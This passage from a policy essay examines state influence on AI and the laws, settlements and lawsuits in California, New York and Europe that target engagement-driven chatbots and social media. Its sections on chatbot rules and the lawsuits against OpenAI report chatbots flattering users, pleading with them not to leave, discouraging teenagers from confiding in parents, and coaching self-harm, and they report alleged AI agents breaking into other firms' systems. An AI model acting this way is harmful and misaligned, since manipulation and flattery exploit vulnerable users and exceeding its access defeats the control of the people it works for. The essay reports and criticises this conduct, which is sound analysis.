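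Within two years of a contract that followed unrest, facial-recognition firms produced about 49% more software and became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not produce measurably less, so the state appears to have expanded the industry as a whole.

Other governments then bought the resulting technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries, and that autocracies and weak democracies are particularly likely to buy it, especially after unrest at home. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the facial-recognition study, warns that a surveillance state's demand for AI can promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing on civil liberties.

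The Chinese government's influence came from being a major customer and controlling data that firms could not easily get elsewhere. Democratic governments have similar advantages in education and health, where they run schools and hospitals and hold exam results and medical records that could help a company build a better AI tutor or diagnostic tool. But sharing these records would risk people's privacy, and giving them to only a few companies could keep out competitors.

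Government purchasing could also help engagement-driven products. A company might use what it learned from a school contract in a companion app, much as Chinese firms with police contracts went on to write more commercial software. Clauses like those in Yitu's contract would prevent the company from keeping the data, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned.

Companies can also influence the government's aims, even in China. Cheng and Lim describe how Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to promote policies for self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. They also found that the government usually holds only a minority stake in AI firms, and that local governments compete to attract these firms with subsidies and permissive rules.

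### Public-interest AI and its scale

Most current programmes to build AI for public purposes are tiny compared with private investment. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that supports public-interest AI, began in February 2025 with $400 million. The largest technology companies are making roughly $800 billion of capital investments in 2026, mainly in data centres. At that rate, they invest $400 million in a little over four hours. The Alignment Project, a fund for safety research led by the UK's AI Security Institute, started in 2025 with £15 million, which those companies invest in about 13 minutes.

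China's government investment funds are much larger. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that they invested $912 billion over a decade across many industries, including AI. Among AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) finds that government funds chose firms that initially looked weaker than those backed by private investors, but that these firms then grew faster. It remains unclear whether the funds have produced enough innovation to justify their cost.

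Gross and Sampat point to another large programme, the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided for a $20 billion technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and $10 billion for regional technology hubs. The table compares these sums with the technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

| Programme | Money | Share of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, at launch | About $20 million | 0.0025% |
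| Current AI, at launch | $400 million | 0.05% |
| OSRD, 1940–45, in 2022 dollars | Over $9 billion | 1.1% |
| CHIPS and Science Act, directorate and hubs | $30 billion | 3.8% |
| Chinese government investment funds, average per year | About $91 billion | 11% |

OSRD's entire budget would cover only about four days of this $800 billion in annual capital spending. At the height of the war, the US government as a whole funded the research behind nearly one in eight patents. The same share of today's capital spending would be about $100 billion a year. Patents and capital spending measure different things, so this is only a rough estimate of what similar influence over the whole AI industry might cost.

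Influencing one kind of product would be much cheaper, because most capital spending goes on computing facilities that can serve tutors, companions and business software. If it cost $3 million to turn an existing model into a tutor, as in the school purchase commitment example, $400 million would pay for 133 attempts. However, the companies that own the underlying models would still control the price and could change how the models behave.

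A public model would reduce this dependence. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer. Its developers don't need advertising or subscription revenue, so they have less reason to train it to keep users coming back. But they would have to keep improving it as commercial models advance.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to stop contractors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without permission. Agencies could similarly refuse to buy chatbots that flatter users or try to keep them from ending a conversation. A company might then remove this behaviour from every product built on the same model, if maintaining separate versions cost more than the lost engagement was worth. Government contracts would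 rarely be large enough to change a companion app that earns nearly all its money from home users.

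## Laws and lawsuits aimed at engagement features

Government contracts have little influence on chatbots that people use at home, but a law can apply to every chatbot available in a state. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed laws on consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Some rules require disclosures, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. Others forbid certain features or require companies to test for harm. The two most comprehensive laws, in California and New York, mainly protect people under 18.

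### California's chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, mostly requires disclosure. If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that the chatbot is AI. The company also needs a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

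Earlier versions of the bill targeted engagement directly, according to the bill history published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation. They would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Companies would also have had to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, much as slot machines do. The legislature removed both requirements, along with one for independent audits, before passing the bill.

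Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same year. *AB 1064* (California State Assembly, 2025) would have barred companies from offering children any AI companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them.

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) combines limits on features with duties to test. From July 2027, a companion that admits children must have these default settings, which only a parent can change:

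- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- A child can spend at most two hours a day on all of the company's companions together.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using several of these tactics when people tried to leave.

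The time limits could still miss dependent users who open a chatbot often but briefly. The limits also apply to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's companion and then open another's.

Under SB 1119, a company also may not use personal information from a child's conversation to target ads, but it may show ads related to products the child mentions wanting during that session. A conversation about buying trainers would therefore keep most of its value to an advertiser.

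Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company has to assess the risks to children, reduce them and document what it did. Independent audits must begin by 2029 and take place every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many that make dedicated companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

Under the testing rules, psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, so a small average rise in loneliness, of the size researchers have measured in trials, would probably not qualify. Auditors must describe a company's safeguards and how it tested them, but they do not have to find out whether children are better off with the product.

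Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes the section of SB 243 on minors, and new California laws usually take effect in January, but the replacement duties don't begin until six months later. As the two laws are written, companies would not have to give minors break reminders during the gap.

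### New York's twelve banned features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot with any of these features:

1. Suggesting that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions.
2. Implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
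3. Presenting messages as its own opinions or emotional appeals.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Unrequested questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct reply.
6. Using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago.
7. Deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
8. Any other feature simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, that the attorney general identifies by regulation.
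9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse.
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help.
11. Optimising engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails.
12. Sexually explicit material.

Only the eleventh ban mentions engagement, and it would still let a company train its model to increase return visits, as long as the result did not override the model's safety rules. The bans on flattery, claimed relationships and personal memory could reduce engagement more, because they remove some of the ways an AI companion keeps its users.

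The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, so it includes general assistants as well as companion apps. This avoids having to decide when an assistant such as ChatGPT has become a companion. The law exempts customer service, workplace tools, and research or technical assistance, but a research or technical tool is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else.

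A company can offer the banned features to adults only after using an approved method to determine that they are not minors. Clicking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The text does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each flattering message as a violation, 1,000 messages could cost a company up to $25 million.

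### Addictive feeds in California and Europe

Newsom also signed AB 1709, which requires social media platforms either to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform, CalMatters reported. An April draft of the bill, summarised in California State Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026), defined an addictive feature as one that is psychologically exploitative, intended to maximise engagement and foreseeably likely to lead to compulsive use.

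The bill began as a complete ban on social media for children. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, worked with legislators to restrict the platforms' design instead. A separate California law from 2025 relies on disclosure, requiring warnings on social media for under-18s that Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) compares to those on tobacco.

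The European Union deals with addictive design through broader laws. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those to minors and mental health. In 2024, after the European Commission opened a case, TikTok agreed to withdraw a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment binding. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendation system broke the act.

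The EU's AI Act bans AI systems, including chatbots, from using manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If a chatbot responds to a goodbye with an emotional plea to stay, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design more directly.

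### The Meta settlement

In 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, arguing that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later with a settlement. A federal judge signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

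Meta (2026) puts its settlement payment at about $18 billion. It will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and make matching payments. The states put the total slightly lower, at up to $17 billion (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

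Meta has to limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta also has to hide the number of likes and mute most notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years, and an independent foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing using data from people who consent.

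Some features that hold attention remain on by default, and teenagers or their parents have to turn off autoplay or replace the recommendation algorithm themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, said the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune as *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). He compared the time limit to rationing cigarettes without changing what is in them, but praised the age checks because they have measurable goals and independent tests.

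Direct messages do not count toward the time limit, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. People also chat with Meta's AI characters in its messaging apps, but Meta's announcement does not mention the characters. If those chats count as direct messages, a teenager who reached the two-hour limit on Instagram could keep talking to a chatbot there.

### Why the payment depends on TikTok and YouTube

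A restriction on one company may move users to another. Suppose a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram has to stop after two. If 45 minutes of the lost hour go to TikTok, total use falls by only 15 minutes. TikTok also gains a larger audience and a stronger reason to improve whatever attracted it.

The settlement is meant to prevent this by giving the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Without one, they would have less reason to start another long case once Meta had paid. Half of Meta's conditional money depends on YouTube matching the $5.3 billion, and the other half depends on TikTok doing the same. If both agreed, the states would collect another $15.9 billion from the three companies.

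Meta's own incentives are mixed. It would owe more money and face stricter limits. The night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both restrictions would last ten years instead of five. But it would lose fewer teenagers to competitors.

The condition gives YouTube and TikTok no reward for joining. Each would pay billions and lose some usage if it joined, and could gain users from Instagram if it stayed out. They are likely to agree only if they expect to lose more from lawsuits or new laws. The Montreal Protocol put more pressure on countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs between members and non-members.

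Even full agreement would still allow heavy use. Meta describes the stricter limit as one hour per app. A teenager who uses only Instagram would go from two hours to one, but someone who uses Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok could spend four hours a day on them without breaking any limit. Companion chatbots from other companies would also remain available.

### Eight states against OpenAI

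On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. The suits also concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, a safety problem unrelated to engagement.

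The states' claim closest to engagement is that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, as the Associated Press puts it in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states argue that OpenAI could have foreseen these harms and that it misled people about its safety testing.

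The HH update could help the states with part of this case. OpenAI has acknowledged that it used users' ratings as a reward signal, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI released the update despite staff objections to its flattery. However, OpenAI soon withdrew it. To show that ChatGPT's agreeableness was a deliberate strategy, the states would need evidence that OpenAI kept ChatGPT agreeable because that increased use.

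OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures, which show that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. OpenAI also wants policies that cover the whole industry.

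An average can hide heavy users. If 95 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and the other five used it for 140 minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes, but one in twenty would exceed California's two-hour limit. OpenAI could address this by publishing how use varies between teenagers, as well as the average.

### Did legal pressure change the products?

Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which apply automatic restrictions to teenagers, in 2024, a year after the states sued. The suit may have prompted the change, but Meta was also facing new state laws and criticism from parents. Some of the settlement's terms only require Meta to keep protections it already had, so the settlement did not introduce those.

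OpenAI's changes are harder to connect to one event. It announced break reminders in early August 2025, about three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued, and introduced parental controls the month after the suit. It launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, while California's legislature was considering SB 1119. The eight states sued two months later, so their suits could not have prompted the launch, although OpenAI may have been trying to avoid further cases.

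Common Sense Media, which assesses media for children, said in October 2026 that some safeguards in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults for now.

Meta's new restrictions apply only in the United States, which suggests that the settlement caused them and that Meta still expects the unrestricted product to be more profitable elsewhere. If Meta had decided that a two-hour limit was good for business, it would have had little reason to withhold it from teenagers in France or Brazil.

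The table applies the earlier distinction between removing features, excluding users and redirecting research.

| Rule | Features it restricts | How users may be excluded | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | Memory, notifications, long sessions and flattery for children | A company that bars children avoids most duties | Some work on measuring harm to children |
| New York's S9051B | Twelve features for minors | A company may bar minors or users who have not proved their age | No direct requirement |
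| AB 1709 | Infinite scroll, autoplay and similar tools for under-16s | A platform may bar under-16s instead | No direct requirement |
| Meta settlement | Like counts, night use and use beyond two hours for teenagers | Meta must remove children under 13 | Independent studies using Meta's data |

A company with few young customers may find it cheaper to bar minors than to build a children's version that complies with the law. Suppose a companion app earns $20 million a year, including $1 million from minors, and a compliant children's version would cost $1.5 million a year. The company would save money by barring minors. Character.AI, a popular companion app, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after families had sued it. Children who leave may be safer, but the company still has a reason to develop the same product for adults.

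SB 1119's risk assessments come closest to redirecting research, since companies have to explain how they evaluated harms to children and which experts they consulted for new tests. A company might hire psychologists to do this. But the effect could be small, because a company may rely entirely on public benchmarks if it justifies that choice.

Neither state's chatbot law requires companies to develop a different kind of product. If restrictions make children less profitable as users of companion chatbots, the theory of directed technical change predicts that companies will shift some work toward products for which the restrictions cost less, such as tutors. But companies could also assign the same engineers to companions for adults.

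### Effects of earlier restrictions

Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. Landes's *California Moves to Block Kids Under 16 From Social Media Apps* reports that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts. The removals show that the law led companies to act on a large scale, but not how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have several accounts or open a new one with a false age. The figure also does not measure sleep, loneliness or time spent on other apps.

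Experiments give some idea of what the newer restrictions might do. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found that a chronological feed greatly reduced time on Facebook and Instagram, but their participants were adults who had no choice about the feed once they joined the trial. Meta's settlement makes such a feed optional, so fewer teenagers are likely to use it than if it were mandatory.

*Digital Addiction* offers more encouraging evidence for time limits, since its screen-time tool reduced phone use. But the people who used the tool had chosen their own limits. A teenager who has to stop after two hours may resent the limit and switch to another app, which someone trying to control their own habits has less reason to do.

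The Meta settlement could produce better evidence. The Free Speech Center reports that it excludes Florida, whose attorney general considered it too weak, and New Mexico, which had won its own case. Meta says the protections apply in participating states. If Meta doesn't extend them to Florida, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and total screen time there with changes in similar states that joined the settlement. New Mexico would be a poor comparison if Meta also had to change its apps there because of the state's separate case.

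Researchers could also compare people just under 18 with those just over 18, when the limits end. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, although leaving school around that age could affect the result. To detect switching between apps, researchers would need data from TikTok, YouTube and chatbot companies as well as Meta.

### Objections to the new laws

The definitions in New York's chatbot law are vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law does not define flattery, for example, so a company might not know whether its chatbot may say "great question".

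These restrictions could affect an AI tutor. Telling a discouraged student that an essay was excellent might count as flattery, and calling itself the student's teacher could imply an authority role. If the student mentioned dyslexia on Monday, the tutor could not use that information on Tuesday. The exception for research and technical assistance might not apply, because a tutor that can discuss history, novels and science is hard to confine to one purpose.

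The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group on an earlier version of the bill, made a similar complaint about educational and general-purpose tools. The group has an interest in lighter regulation, but the problem remains in the final text. The attorney general could reduce it by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden replies. California's wording is easier to apply here because it forbids only praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context.

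Free speech is another objection. *Request for veto* (2026), a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that AB 1709 would force young people onto "a dysfunctional, stripped-down version of social media" and so burden their right to speak and receive information. EPIC disagrees because the final law lets platforms keep young users if they remove the features.

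In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law on addictive feeds take effect but blocked the law's requirement to hide like and share counts by default, according to Ungovr, a guide to state laws. Meta has since agreed in its settlement to hide like counts from teenagers. A settlement can therefore secure a change that a state might be unable to impose by law, but it binds only the company that signs it.

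New York's chatbot law forbids particular kinds of statements, including opinions, so it may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a limit on notifications would be. The state would probably argue that the law regulates the design of a commercial product for children.

Rules for minors also require companies to find out which users are minors. This can mean collecting identity documents or estimating age from a user's face or behaviour, which creates privacy risks for adults too. New York requires companies to delete the information afterwards and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California lets companies avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's protections, but a company that relies on engagement has a strong reason to check ages instead.

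State laws may not last if the federal government opposes them. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress could pass a law that overrides state laws. Companies that expect this may delay expensive changes to their research and make only changes they can easily reverse, such as switching off notifications. A single national standard would spare them from following many different laws, but it might be weaker than New York's.

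Most of the protections don't cover adults, although most of the experiments on sycophancy and attachment tested adults. Under Meta's settlement, adults can choose individual controls such as reminders but can't adopt the full teenage settings. Legislators generally have more freedom to protect children, and many adults would object to a daily limit on their conversations. Some adults might still want a chatbot that doesn't flatter them or remember personal details. Adults could get one indirectly under New York's law, because a company that doesn't check users' ages has to give them the restricted version.
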